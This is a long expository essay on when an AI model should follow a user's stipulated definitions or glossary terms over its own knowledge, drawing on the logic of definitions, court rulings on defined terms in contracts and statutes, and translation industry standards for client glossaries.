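# When an AI should follow a user's stipulated convention over its own knowledge

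## What a stipulated convention is and what it cannot change

A stipulated convention is a user's instruction to an AI model to use a word, symbol, unit, label or translation in a stated way for a stated purpose. For example, a translation agency might send a text with a glossary of the translations its client requires. A researcher might want "young" to cover everyone under 35 in a survey summary, and an engineer might want all pressures in bar. Contracts and statutes similarly contain defined terms, which are words given a specific meaning within the document and often capitalized.

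Most stipulated conventions cause no difficulty, but some conflict with what the model has learned. ("The model" here always means a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce more text.) The conflict arises either because a word normally means something else or because the instruction includes a factual claim that the model's training contradicts. The model can then comply, comply and mention the conflict, ask first, or decline. The right choice depends a good deal on the kind of instruction. Philosophers and logicians drew the relevant distinctions for mathematics and dictionaries, but those distinctions apply here with little change.

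### Reporting a meaning and laying one down

People define words for at least two purposes, which Hitchcock, in *Definition*, calls reporting and stipulating. To report a meaning, as dictionaries do, is to claim that people have actually used the word that way, and the claim can be wrong. To stipulate a meaning is to tell readers how to take the word in a particular context, which involves no claim about anyone else's usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) illustrates stipulation with an invented word, "raimex", which is to mean a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Nobody can object that raimexes are really something else. The same holds for old words. Belnap (1993), in *On Rigorous Definitions*, counts giving an old word a new technical meaning as stipulation, and mathematicians do this when they call a certain kind of set a "group".

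A stipulation, taken purely as a definition, is neither true nor false, so a model does not assert anything false just by following one. Suppose a user defines "billion" as 10<sup>12</sup> for one report. This changes the meaning of "billion" but not the number of people in the world, which is about eight thousand million. In that report, "the world has about 0.008 billion people" is therefore true, and "the world has about 8 billion people" would be false.

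Users' instructions often combine a stipulation about what a word will mean with a report of how people use it. Hitchcock notes that a person who makes a vague term precise does both. He adds a third act, advocating, in which someone uses a definition to take a position on an issue. A user might write, "Use billion for 10<sup>12</sup>, as Americans do." The model can follow the stipulation and still correct the false report about American usage.

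### Two tests of a proper definition

Logicians have long held that there are limits on what anyone can stipulate, even if a stipulation cannot be false. Belnap derives the standard limits from the idea that a definition should explain all of a word's meaning and do nothing else. The first requirement leads to a test called eliminability, and the second to one called conservativeness.

Eliminability requires that, given the definition, every sentence containing the defined word has an equivalent that uses only vocabulary the reader already had. For example, "Ann has two siblings" becomes "Ann has two brothers or sisters in total". Formally, let *T* be everything the community already accepts, *D* the definition and *S* the new word. *D* satisfies eliminability if for every sentence *B* containing *S* there is a sentence *B′* without *S* such that *T* and *D* together prove that *B* holds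 if and only if *B′* does.

Conservativeness requires that if *T* and *D* together imply a sentence that does not contain the new word, *T* alone must already imply it. A definition of "sibling" may let us prove new sentences about siblings, but it must not let us prove anything new about the moon. In the *Definitions* article's example, no stipulation can make Mercury larger than Venus.

Belnap gives a less obvious example of a violation. A gang member called Wordsmith introduces the word "noid" by announcing that everyone across Divider Street is a noid and that every noid is a born loser. The gang can now conclude that everyone across the street is a born loser, a sentence that does not contain "noid", even though Wordsmith seemed only to be explaining a new word. Belnap calls it "bad manners" to introduce a new claim through a definition in this way, but the same announcements would be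 innocent if the gang were already committed to that conclusion. The test depends on what the community accepted beforehand, so nobody can apply it to the wording alone.

The logician Arthur Prior produced the most famous failure in 1960, with a made-up connective called "tonk". A connective is a word such as "and" or "or" that joins two sentences, and Prior defined his by two rules of inference. From any sentence *A* one may infer "*A* tonk *B*", whatever *B* is. From "*A* tonk *B*" one may infer *B*. The first rule is borrowed from "or" and the second from "and", and each is harmless in its original home. Together they allow the following:

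1. Paris is in France.
2. Therefore, Paris is in France tonk Paris is in Peru.
3. Therefore, Paris is in Peru.

Any sentence could replace the last one, so every sentence can be proved in a language that contains tonk. *How we learned to stop worrying and love tonk* (Estrada-González and Romero-Rodríguez, 2025) explains Prior's conclusion that rules alone cannot give a connective its meaning. Belnap's conclusion was narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sentence Connectives in Formal Logic*, he proposed that a connective with given rules exists only if adding those rules is conservative, though this proposal has its own problems. The three-line argument also needs transitivity, the principle that if *A* yields *B* and *B* yields *C*, then *A* yields *C*, and logicians have since built systems without transitivity in which tonk does no damage. Those systems are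 of little practical use here, because readers of manuals and leaflets chain their inferences in the ordinary way.

Both tests are disputed. In his work with Anil Gupta on circular concepts such as truth, Belnap himself gave up eliminability but kept conservativeness in full. Some philosophers of mathematics defend definitions of number that imply there are infinitely many objects, which makes those definitions non-conservative. These disputes concern the foundations of logic and arithmetic. Neither side thinks a stipulation can settle an empirical question such as the size of a planet, and nearly all the conventions that users give to AI models concern empirical matters.

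No definition permits replacing the defined term with its definition in every context. If a report that uses "billion" for 10<sup>12</sup> quotes a minister who spoke of "two billion", the word inside the quotation marks keeps the minister's meaning. Belnap concludes that any sensible act of defining must refer to the contexts for which it is intended. For a stipulated convention, these contexts are the texts, passages and period to which it applies, which together make up its scope. Users rarely state the scope, so a model often has to infer it.

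### Three cases

Three instructions will serve as examples from here on.

- Case A: a machinery firm's glossary fixes the German word "Schraube" as "screw", though some of the parts in question are bolts.
- Case B: a user says that "billion" means 10<sup>12</sup> in a report.
- Case C: a user says that in a patient leaflet, 5 mg and 50 mg tablets of a drug count as equivalent.

Case B is the clearest example. The definition is eliminable because a reader who knows the convention can replace "billion" with "10<sup>12</sup>" or "million million" throughout the report. It is also conservative because the choice of word doesn't determine any sum of money, population or distance. A debt of 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> euros is the same size before and after the stipulation.

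Both tests, however, assume that the defined word is new to the language, and "billion" is not. To apply them, one has to treat the user's "billion" as a new word with the same spelling as the old one, and suspend the old one for as long as the convention lasts. If both meanings stay in force, then 10<sup>9</sup> equals 10<sup>12</sup>, one equals a thousand, and in ordinary logic anything can be proved from such a contradiction, as with tonk. A model that adopts the convention but copies "4 billion" unchanged from an American source inflates the figure a thousandfold. To follow the convention, it must write "0.004 billion" or "4,000 million".

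Case A also passes, with a complication. The glossary makes "screw" in the English manual mean whatever threaded fastener the German text calls a "Schraube". "Tighten the four screws" becomes "tighten the four threaded fasteners", and no meaning is lost. The glossary entry implies nothing about the parts themselves. "Schraube" can mean either "screw" or "bolt", and the firm has chosen "screw" as its label without claiming that the German word never means "bolt". It may have done so to match its parts catalogue.

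A convention can be logically faultless and still mislead a reader who hasn't seen it. A bolt typically takes a nut, while a screw usually bites into the part itself. A fitter who has never seen the manual's glossary reads "screw" in the ordinary sense and may conclude that no nut is needed. The word has then led the fitter to a new, false belief about the part. The definition doesn't support that belief, because it set the ordinary meaning aside, but the fitter doesn't know this. Such a person is an outside reader, someone who will read or act on the output without having seen the convention. The two classical tests cannot detect this problem because they cover only what follows for people who have the definition in front of them. The same problem arises with "billion" once the report leaves the user's office.

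The instruction in case C is worded like the other two but does more than define a word. It fails eliminability because it says only that one pair of tablets counts as equivalent. This leaves open whether a 10 mg tablet is equivalent to a 20 mg one, so a reader cannot replace the word in general. The user could easily fix this by declaring that no other pair counts. The failure of conservativeness is more serious. In a patient leaflet, "equivalent" means that people may take one tablet in place of the other, so the instruction implies that "a patient prescribed one 5 mg tablet may take one 50 mg tablet instead". That sentence does not contain the word "equivalent", nothing known about the drug supported it beforehand, and it describes a tenfold dose. Like "noid", "equivalent" has been given an easy condition for applying it and a serious consequence when it applies.

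Case A and the leaflet both use an ordinary word that brings ordinary consequences with it, but they differ in what the user needs the word to do. The machinery firm would prefer readers to drop every association of "screw" and treat it as a bare label, while the leaflet is pointless unless patients act on "equivalent" in its usual sense. The same words can be a harmless convention when used for a different purpose. A wholesaler who asks for 5 mg and 50 mg packs to count as equivalent in a tally of packs sold wants each pack to add one to the total, whatever its strength, and nobody will choose a dose from that tally.

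Belnap advises separating definitions like the one in case C into their parts. When Le Verrier introduced "Vulcan" as a name for "the planet responsible" for an irregularity in the sky, he both asserted that exactly one such planet existed and named it. Relativity later accounted for the irregularity, and there was no planet. Case C likewise combines an assertion, that patients may swap the tablets, with a definition, that swappable tablets are to be called "equivalent". The definition is unobjectionable, but the assertion needs evidence like any other medical claim, and the user's authority over words does not supply any. Belnap also distinguishes assertions that are explicit in a definition from those that its form conceals. The assertion in case C is concealed, because "count as" sounds as if it only settles how a word will be used.

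A model therefore cannot tell conventions from factual claims by phrases such as "means", "let" or "count as". It has to work out what the stipulation implies in the old vocabulary, and whether those implications were already established. If two brands of the same 5 mg tablet really are interchangeable, for example, an instruction worded just like case C would add no new claim. The model can only tell that situation from case C by using the knowledge that the user may appear to be asking it to set aside.

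### What a model falls back on, and what it can do about a conflict

A model's prior is the meaning or fact it learned in training and uses unless the prompt specifies otherwise. In the English text used to train models, "billion" nearly always stands for 10<sup>9</sup>. Training fits the model's output to such patterns, so a model asked to write out a billion in digits will normally produce nine zeros. Because this association is learned rather than stored as a definition that can be overwritten, it remains when a user stipulates a different meaning, and the model may still use the usual one. Researchers check for this with redefinition tests, which give a familiar word or symbol a new meaning and record which meaning the model uses.

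The definition of a prior covers both meanings and facts, but the three cases require us to distinguish them. The prior that "billion" means 10<sup>9</sup> is about a word, and a user can replace it within the scope of a convention. The prior that a 50 mg tablet contains ten times as much of the drug as a 5 mg tablet is about the world. A model's factual priors are sometimes wrong or out of date, and the user may have information that corrects them, but the model has to judge any such correction as a factual claim.

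When a convention conflicts with a prior, a model that goes ahead with the task can respond in several ways. Silent compliance is following the convention without mentioning the conflict. In case B, the model writes "3 billion" for 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> without comment, which is fine if everyone who reads the report knows the rule. Silent override is replacing the user's convention with the model's own usage without saying so. The model writes "3 trillion" or, worse, writes "5 billion" to mean 5 × 10<sup>9</sup>. A reader who trusts the convention will take the second figure to be a thousand times its real size and will see nothing on the page that reveals the error.

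A flag is a short statement telling the user that a convention conflicts with the model's knowledge and where the conflict matters. The model writes "3 billion" as instructed and adds, outside the report, that most English-speaking readers will take this as 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> unless the first page explains the usage. In case A, it keeps "screw" throughout and lists the places where the part appears to be a bolt. The user still decides on the wording, and may know things about the catalogue or the readership that the model does not. A flag works less well in case C, because only the user sees the flag about the dosage, and the patient still receives a leaflet containing the false claim.

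## How courts treat defined terms

When a document defines a word differently from its ordinary meaning, American and English courts usually follow the definition. They check which parts of the document the definition covers, apply it there, and then ask whether the result is so absurd that the drafters cannot have intended it. Much of the disagreement among judges is about this last question, and a model faces a similar question whenever a stipulated convention leads to a strange result.

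### A target of $74.1 million or $23.4 million

In November 2015 Condor Capital agreed to sell a portfolio of car loans to CALS Investors. CALS would pay a price at closing. If it later reached two targets, it would also start paying Condor a share of what it collected from the loans. The parties called one of these targets the "MOIC Target". MOIC stands for "multiple of invested capital", the amount an investor gets back for each dollar put in.

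In *Condor Capital Corp. v CALS Invs., LLC*, the trial judge, Scarpulla (2018), worked through a chain of definitions. The MOIC Target was 115% of the "Target". The Target was an amount equal to the "Closing Cash Purchase Price", which was 47% of the unpaid principal on the loans minus $2.5 million, or $64,464,497. CALS had paid much less, because Condor owed it about $44.1 million of the money the loans had brought in before closing. After the parties offset the two debts, CALS owed only $20,389,153.90.

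Condor argued that money CALS had never paid could not be "invested capital". The two readings gave very different targets:

- under the definition, 1.15 × $64,464,497 ≈ $74.1 million
- on Condor's reading, 1.15 × $20,389,153.90 ≈ $23.4 million

A lower target benefited Condor because it was to receive 30% of whatever CALS collected beyond the amount needed to reach both targets. The first payment was due on 31 July 2017 under CALS's figures and three months earlier under Condor's, and the total would also have been different.

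Scarpulla applied the definition. Condor was a sophisticated business that could have bargained for a target based on the net payment but had not. The judge called Condor's argument "not unreasonable", so refused to penalise the company for bringing a frivolous claim. A clear definition can therefore prevail over a sensible reading that better fits the ordinary meaning of the words.

The appeal judges unanimously upheld the decision in January 2020. They also considered whether enforcing the definition would be "absurd, commercially unreasonable or contrary to the reasonable expectations of the parties", and held that it would not (FindLaw, *Condor Capital Corp. v. CALS Investors, LLC*). They gave no reasons on this point, but a buyer may well want to recover the full agreed price of the loans, plus 15%, before sharing any profit. They also refused to let Condor search for outside evidence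 of what the parties had meant, because it could only be used to create an ambiguity in a clear text. The law firm Schlam Stone & Dolan, in *Contract's Definition of Term Controls* (2020), counts this predictability among the reasons businesses worldwide choose New York law for their contracts.

A model calculating the MOIC Target from this contract should therefore start from $64,464,497, regardless of what it has learned about invested capital. It could add that this base is about three times the cash CALS put in, because a user who hasn't read the definition may not expect that.

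### Where the definition applies

Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected the company of breaking securities law, and soon afterwards lost his job. Most people would call him a whistleblower. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information "to the Commission", meaning the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Somers had not contacted.

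The section of the Act that protects whistleblowers from retaliation also offers them cash awards. Somers argued that the definition of "whistleblower" applied only to the awards, and that the word should keep its ordinary sense for the protection. Ginsburg (2018), in *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, rejected this because Congress had written that the definition applied "in this section", which contained both. All nine justices agreed that Somers should lose.

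Many drafters introduce their definitions with the phrase "unless the context otherwise requires", which lets a court use another meaning where the definition plainly does not fit. A user who defined "billion" as 10<sup>12</sup> with that proviso would in effect be telling the model to leave "two billion" unchanged in a quotation from a minister.

The definition in Somers's case had no such proviso, but American courts sometimes make an exception without one. Somers relied on two decisions in which the Supreme Court had put aside a definition that seemed to govern. In 1949, applying the definition would have destroyed one of the statute's major purposes, and in 2014, the definition was incompatible with the regulatory scheme Congress had set up. Ginsburg accepted both decisions but found nothing comparable in Dodd-Frank, whose main aim was to get people to report violations to the SEC. Courts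 can therefore make an exception that the statute doesn't mention, but they need a stronger reason than an awkward fit.

### How absurd a result has to be

The lower court had sided with Somers because it thought the definition narrowed one clause of the Act "to the point of absurdity". That clause protects people who report wrongdoing to others, such as their managers. If whistleblowers must also have reported to the SEC, the clause protects only people who do both, and the lower court thought few would.

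Ginsburg answered that the clause would still protect employees who reported both internally and to the SEC. An employer may fire someone for an internal report without knowing that the SEC has received the same report. About 80% of the people who received awards in 2016 had reported internally before going to the SEC, so double reporting was not rare. Ignoring the definition would also have had odd results. An employee who told the FBI about a colleague's drug dealing might have qualified as a whistleblower under a securities law. The definition left some deserving people unprotected, but that narrow or even harsh result was not absurd.

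Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reproduces a simpler example of a literal reading that does go too far, from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. A manufacturer agrees to pay a royalty of 50 cents per thousand feet of pipe for an output of up to 5 million feet a year, and 30 cents per thousand "for an output of over 5,000,000 feet". Read literally, the lower rate covers the whole output once the total passes 5 million, so the manufacturer would owe $2,000 for 4 million feet but only $1,800 for 6 million. The Restatement applies the lower rate only to the excess, so the royalty on 6 million feet is $2,500 plus $300, or $2,800.

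*Chartbrook Ltd v Persimmon Homes Ltd & Ors* (Hope, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2009), a decision of the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, dealt with a mistake of this kind. Persimmon, a housebuilder, had agreed to build flats on Chartbrook's land and to pay a fixed value for the land plus an "Additional Residential Payment". The contract defined this payment as 23.4% of the price achieved for each flat "in excess of" a figure called the Minimum Guaranteed Residential Unit Value, less certain selling costs. For a typical flat, the minimum was £53,438 and the parties expected a sale price of about £200,000.

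Chartbrook followed the grammar: subtract the minimum from the price, then take 23.4% of what is left. Persimmon said that the parties had meant to take 23.4% of the price first and pay only the amount by which it exceeded the minimum. If we ignore the selling costs, the additional payment on one flat would be:

| Sale price | Chartbrook: 23.4% × (price − £53,438) | Persimmon: (23.4% × price) − £53,438, if positive |
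|---|---|---|
| £200,000 | £34,296 | nothing |
| £250,000 | £45,996 | £5,062 |

The payment for the whole development came to £4,484,862 on Chartbrook's reading of the definition and £897,051 on Persimmon's. Three of the four judges in the lower courts had preferred Chartbrook's reading.

The House of Lords reversed them. Lord Hoffmann, who gave the main opinion, said a court may correct the wording as much as necessary if it is clear both that something has gone wrong with the language and what a reasonable person would have understood the parties to mean. Here the grammatical reading would make an "additional" payment due on every flat unless prices fell by about three quarters. Nobody who wanted to guard against such a fall would have chosen a figure as exact as £53,438, which the parties had calculated as the value of the land under one flat.

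Lord Hoffmann said that a contract can heavily favour one side and still mean what it says, because an outsider cannot tell whether a generous clause was given in exchange for a concession elsewhere or was simply a bad bargain. Condor lost because its definition, though expensive for it, made sense as part of the deal, while Persimmon won because the literal reading in *Chartbrook* left the whole payment schedule without a rational purpose.

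The test still depends on judgement. Lord Hoffmann admitted that an interpretation can seem tolerable to one judge and commercially absurd to another, and four experienced judges had just split three to one over this definition. A model should be no more confident than those judges when it senses that a user's formula "can't be right". It should raise the concern rather than change the formula without telling anyone.

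### Whether the ordinary meaning survives

When a definition is unclear, the ordinary meaning of the defined term can help a court interpret it. The first judge in *Chartbrook* gave the ordinary meaning no role. He reasoned that, since the parties had defined their terms, phrases such as "minimum guaranteed" could just as well have been algebraic symbols. Hope and colleagues disagreed because people usually choose a label that sums up what they are about to define. "Minimum guaranteed" and "additional" both suggested a basic payment that might or might not grow. In Condor's case, the label "invested capital" suggested a different meaning from the definition, but the definition was unambiguous and the judges gave the label no weight.

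In the most disputed American case on this question, a woman named Bond spread irritating chemicals on another woman's car, door knob and mailbox out of romantic jealousy, and the other woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under a statute that implements the international treaty on chemical weapons. The statute defines "chemical weapon" broadly enough to cover any toxic chemical unless the person has a peaceful purpose, and Bond's purpose was not peaceful.

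In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Bond had not used a chemical weapon. No ordinary speaker would use the phrase for what she did, and the majority thought it fair to consider the ordinary meaning of a defined term when the definition reaches far beyond it. Otherwise, the majority wrote, a parent who thinks of poisoning the children's goldfish with a little vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon. Justice Scalia agreed that Bond should win but rejected this argument, replying that the ordinary meaning was "undoubtedly beside the point, since the Act supplies its own definition" (quoted in Blackman, 2014, *Scalia Schools Roberts On Statutory Interpretation*).

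Four years later, in Somers's case, the Supreme Court sounded much more like Scalia when it said that a court must follow an explicit definition even if it varies from ordinary meaning. The two decisions are compatible, though they differ in tone. The *Bond* majority relied on what it called an "exceptional convergence of factors". The definition covered things that nobody associates with the term, Congress had been thinking about warfare and terrorism, and the broad reading would have moved ordinary local assaults into the federal courts. Courts do not normally assume that Congress intends such a shift unless it says so clearly. In Somers's case the definition was narrower than the everyday word, and it served the purpose Congress had stated.

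*Bond* is therefore weak support for a general rule that ordinary meaning limits a definition, but it identifies a situation that models will meet often, because users write definitions quickly and with typical cases in mind. Suppose a researcher defines "young" as under 35 for a survey summary, and the data include toddlers in the respondents' households. The definition covers the toddlers, but the researcher was probably thinking of adults. The model can't determine what the researcher wants from the everyday meaning of "young", but it can use that meaning to recognize a case the researcher may not have considered.

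### Private dictionaries and people who have not seen them

The definitions above were all written down. *Fox Film Corporation v. Springer*, a New York decision of 1937, concerned terms that the parties understood but the judges did not. A film distributor had licensed 58 films to a chain of theatres and was to receive "50% overage", a share of the profits, on six of them. The parties disagreed about whether to calculate the overage for each film separately or for all six together, which would let a loss on one film reduce the profit on another.

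The contract in *Fox Film Corporation v. Springer* was full of film-trade jargon, a language in which Lehman (1937) wrote that "we are illiterate". Parties may use their own special dictionaries, but when they ask outsiders to interpret a contract, "they must furnish them with the dictionaries they have used". The court ordered a new trial so that witnesses could explain the words, rather than relying on its own understanding of them.

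If both parties gave a term the same meaning, that meaning generally governs, however unusual it is. In another of the Restatement's examples, which Open Casebook reproduces, a contract for horsemeat scraps requires "minimum 50% protein", and both parties know that their trade treats 49.5% as 50%, so a court should read the contract that way. If the parties gave the term different meanings, one party's meaning prevails if the other knew of it, or had reason to, and the first had no such warning about the other's meaning. If neither party's meaning prevails under this test, neither is bound.

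Under this rule, the user's meaning nearly always prevails over the model's prior. A user who writes "billion means 10<sup>12</sup> here" has told the model the intended meaning and has no reason to suspect that the model is using another one.

Courts differ on how much of a private dictionary the parties must write down. Williston's treatise, quoted by LexBlog, gives the traditional view that parties may supply their own glossary, but that an unwritten code known only to them cannot serve as a written contract. English judges admit more evidence. Hope and colleagues accept proof that the parties habitually used a word in an unconventional sense. They distinguish this from a shipping case about whether "after 12 months" meant "at the end of 12 months" or "at any time after that". There was no private dictionary to prove in that case because both are normal meanings of "after".

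American patent law is stricter. A patent's claims define what its owner can stop others from making, and its specification explains the invention at greater length. Craig Thorner had a patent on game equipment that vibrates, with small motors "attached to" a flexible pad. Sony argued that "attached" meant fixed to the outside, because the specification used the word only for motors on an outer surface and described motors inside an object as "embedded". Moore (2012), in *Thorner v. Sony Computer Entertainment America LLC*, held that consistent usage was not enough. An inventor who wants a special meaning must state it clearly, for instance in a sentence of the form "'multiple embossed' means ...". The specification also included the phrase "attached to [an] outer surface", where "outer surface" would have been unnecessary if "attached" already meant fixed to the outside.

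Crouch (2024), in *Thorner and the (Not So) Bright Line Rules of Claim Construction*, counts more than 9,000 citations of the decision but argues that the rule is less clear-cut in practice than its wording suggests. Law360's *Taking a closer look at fed circ claim construction split* (2024) contrasts the decision with an earlier ruling that gives judges more freedom to infer a special meaning from the specification as a whole. A strict rule makes most sense where strangers rely on the text, as a patent owner's competitors do, but it would be out of place in a private conversation. If a user has written "billion" for 10<sup>12</sup> five times without defining it, a model should adopt that meaning or ask about it.

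Courts may also consider less background when outsiders will rely on a document. Hope and colleagues describe a dispute over a bill of lading, the document that a carrier issues for goods on a ship. The front and back identified different carriers. The judges relied on the front alone because the bankers who handle such bills could not be expected to read the small print on the back. In another case, judges interpreting a company's articles of association ignored facts that all the original signatories knew, since anyone may consult the articles on the public register. Courts do not limit the background in this way for ordinary contracts, so a person who takes one over from a party has to ask about the background or accept the risk of not knowing it.

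When a model writes a document, the important question is again who will read it. The user and the model know the stipulated definition, but a fitter who consults the manual in case A does not. Lehman's remedy of supplying the definition works well there, because the firm can print a line at the front saying that "screw" includes bolts. It would not work in case C, because a patient who read that 5 mg and 50 mg tablets count as equivalent would still take the wrong dose.

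### What carries over to a user's instructions

A contract's definitions bind the parties because both sides agreed to them. A user's stipulated convention involves no such agreement and is closer to a client's instructions to a professional. Those instructions have authority because the work is done for the client, who can change them at any time.

The law also enforces definitions made without agreement. Congress defined "whistleblower" without Somers's agreement, an inventor drafts a patent alone, and companies choose how to define the profit measures they report to investors. A one-sided definition can therefore still be binding, but the reasons for holding someone to it are different. When a court holds Condor to its own contract, it protects CALS, which made the deal on those terms. When a user writes a bad formula, there is usually no other party to protect. Enforcing the mistake hurts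 the user and helps nobody, so the model should point it out.

Courts read unclear terms against their drafter for a similar reason, to protect people who had no say in the wording. Open Casebook's *Contract Law* reproduces the Restatement's account of standard forms, such as insurance policies, which customers sign without reading. Courts resolve doubts against the company that wrote the form. They also protect customers by leaving out a term altogether if the company had reason to think that the customer would have refused the deal on learning of it, for instance because the term is bizarre or oppressive. A model has no interests at stake in a user's glossary, and would achieve nothing by reading it against the user. Here, the outside readers are the people who had no say in the wording. If an instruction about a leaflet could mean two things, and one of them would mislead patients, the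 reasoning behind the rule is grounds for choosing the other.

Courts also interpret contracts after the event, when they cannot send them back for redrafting. American judges disagree about how much outside evidence to hear. In *Contract Interpretation Redux*, Schwartz and Scott (2010) count 38 states that keep mainly to the text and nine that admit more of the context. They defend the majority approach. They concede that more evidence makes an interpretation more accurate, but argue that it is expensive and that most businesses would rather accept an occasional error than pay for it. They also think parties should have to specify any technical meanings in the contract, because otherwise a party to a dispute could gain by claiming a special meaning that the other side never shared. Hope and colleagues exclude evidence of negotiations from English cases partly for the same reasons of cost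 and predictability.

Little of this applies to a model in conversation with the person who wrote the instruction. That person rarely has a motive to misreport what they meant, and asking takes seconds. A 1960 case, which Open Casebook also reprints, shows the value of asking even in litigation. A Swiss company had ordered "chicken" from a New York exporter and received older birds fit only for stewing. It sued, saying that "chicken" meant young birds for frying. The exporter's secretary testified that when he asked the buyer's contact what kind was wanted, the contact answered "any kind of chickens". Judge Friendly relied partly on this testimony in deciding for the exporter.

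A model cannot always ask the user what a term means. A firm may have it translate thousands of pages overnight, when nobody is available to answer. The model is then in a position closer to a judge's, because it has to choose a reading from the text and context. Unlike a judge, it can note its choice so that the user can reverse it in the morning.

Courts also distinguish what an agreement means from what effect it will have, and a model should do the same. In the Restatement's example, which Open Casebook includes, an employer and a worker clearly agree on a wage below the legal minimum. A court will understand the term but refuse to give it effect. If a term is unconscionable, judges should deal with it directly "rather than by spurious interpretation", without pretending that it means something milder. A model that received case C could make that mistake by deciding that "equivalent"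 must only mean "containing the same drug" and quietly writing a harmless leaflet. The user would then wrongly believe that the leaflet told patients they could swap the tablets. The model should instead tell the user openly that the instruction is clear and that it will not put that claim in front of patients.

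## What translators do when a client's glossary looks wrong

A translator who doubts an entry in a client's glossary can ask about it before anyone reads the translation. In two public discussions, most translators who had faced this problem said they tell the client, but they disagreed about which word to use while waiting for an answer. Industry standards require translators to follow the client's terminology and raise queries, but give little guidance on entries that look wrong.

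### From the specification to a corrected glossary

Companies often buy translations through an agency, where a project manager deals with the client and hands the text to a translator. *Standard Practice for Language Translation* (2023), from the American standards organisation ASTM, describes the usual sequence. The client and the agency agree on written specifications, including the audience, the purpose and whether a glossary exists. The project manager prepares the text and, if it needs new terms, sends it to a terminologist. The translator writes a draft, an editor who knows both languages compares it with the original, and a second editor may read the translation without the original. The project manager checks the result against the specifications before delivering it.

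Translators send queries up the same chain. In the American Translators Association's *How to Deal with Questions During a Translation Project*, Matis (2017) advises project managers to answer what they can from earlier jobs and forward the rest to the client in batches. The client may then have to find someone who knows the answer, such as an engineer for a product feature or the Amsterdam sales team for a Dutch term.

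The answers can then improve the glossary. *Lost for Words* (Calvert, 2016) describes how a small German translation company manages its terms. Reviewers add new entries and note problems with existing ones, and each term's record has fields for its source and validator. Calvert considers the source a good indication of reliability, because there is little to argue about if the client already uses the term in its own documents.

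Glossaries need this maintenance because their sources vary. According to Calvert, interns or students may have compiled the translations, or the client may have got them from an overseas subsidiary that paid little attention to the concepts in the source language. The instruction to use the glossary carries the client's authority, but whoever wrote a particular entry may have known less about the subject than the translator does.

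Many translation jobs come without a glossary. Muegge (2015), in *Do translation standards encourage effective terminology management?*, cites a survey of more than 1,500 linguists, 92% of whom called terminology management a very important part of translation. Only 15% of clients took the lead in managing terminology, according to the same survey.

### What the standards require

ISO 17100 is the strictest of the three standards that Muegge reviewed, and agencies can obtain certification under it. It uses "can" for possibilities and "shall" for requirements. A client and an agency *can* agree that the agency will prepare terminology, but translators *shall* comply with any terminology the client provides.

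Following the glossary is one of a translator's several duties. *ISO standards and working processes at the United Nations language services* (Barros, 2017) paraphrases the full list, which includes client terminology, accuracy of meaning, and the readers and purpose of the translation. A translator cannot satisfy all of these if the glossary's word is inaccurate. The list doesn't rank them, but the standard requires translators to send any queries to the project manager, which leaves the decision to people who can consult the client.

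The other two standards were only guidance when Muegge reviewed them. The 2014 edition of ASTM F2575 recommended putting terms that need a particular translation into a termbase supplied by the client or the agency. If no termbase existed, the agency would create at least a glossary. The 2012 edition of ISO 11669 called terminology work "crucial to nearly all translation projects" and advised agencies to extract any terms missing from the client's resources.

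Muegge found that the standards justified terminology work only as a way to avoid errors and inconsistency, although a good glossary also makes translators faster and can save a large team a round of editing to harmonise their terms. Muegge also found no sample workflow and no detailed advice on software. The clauses Muegge quotes also give translators no procedure for handling an entry they believe is wrong, and that gap matters more here than the ones Muegge identified.

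Later editions have filled some of these gaps. ISO's *Translation projects* (2024), which replaced the 2012 text of ISO 11669, has sections on terminology work and query management and a checklist of terminology needs. It also puts more weight on risk assessment and on the client and agency's shared responsibility for the specifications. ISO 17100 is still in its 2015 edition, but a working group has drafted a replacement, according to ISO's *Translation services*.

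### Terms a translator dislikes and terms that mislead

Translators sometimes call a term "wrong" when they would merely have chosen another. In *What do you do when a glossary provided by your client contains wrong translations?* (ProZ.com Staff, 2015), a discussion on a website for translators, one contributor recalled working for an agency that told its staff to discuss with clients which terms were "preferential" and which were correct. Clients confuse the two as well, and staff often needed to have this conversation after a client had reviewed a translation and marked perfectly good terms as wrong.

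A preferential term is one the translator dislikes but readers will understand correctly, while an incorrect term gives readers a false idea of the original's meaning. The German word "Umsatz", for example, means the money a company takes in from sales. Calvert reports that different German companies want it translated as "sales", "revenue", "revenues" or "turnover". A translator who prefers "revenue" has no good reason to change "turnover" in an annual report, because investors will understand either. But in a staff magazine for American employees, "turnover" might suggest that people are leaving.

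Calvert's other accounting example is more serious. "Rechnungsabgrenzungsposten" means "prepaid expenses" on the assets side of a balance sheet and "deferred income" on the liabilities side. If a glossary gave only "prepaid expenses", a translator who used it on both sides would report money the company had received in advance as money it had paid in advance. The entry is correct for assets, so the problem is its scope, as with "Schraube" in case A.

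Translators usually use the client's term at first. Calvert lists customer acceptance, consistency and correctness as the main aims of terminology work, and says that when acceptance and correctness conflict, acceptance almost always takes priority, "at least initially". This is sensible for preferential terms, because a client gains little from a slightly better word that differs from the one on its website and in last year's manual.

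For incorrect terms, the decision should depend more on the possible harm. Calvert suggests grading terminology errors by their likelihood and their consequences, from amusement among colleagues to injury or death caused by faulty operating instructions. A mistake in a vice president's job title is embarrassing, but one in a product name may mean stopping the presses. ASTM classifies a user manual error that could injure someone as a high legal risk.

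Translators who suspect an error should also consider whether they are only expressing a preference. Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014) observe in *MQM* that even bilingual reviewers who evaluate translations often make "subjective statements of taste" and sometimes disagree dramatically.

### How a better word can lose points

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a system for classifying translation errors so that reviewers rely less on taste. Two W3C documents describe it. *MQM Top Level (2020-06-06)* lists "wrong term" and "inconsistent with termbase" as separate errors, and *MQM Terminology* defines an error as a violation of a rule of good writing or good translation "according to specifications". If the specifications include a glossary that requires "screw", a reviewer can therefore mark "bolt" as an error even where the part is a bolt.

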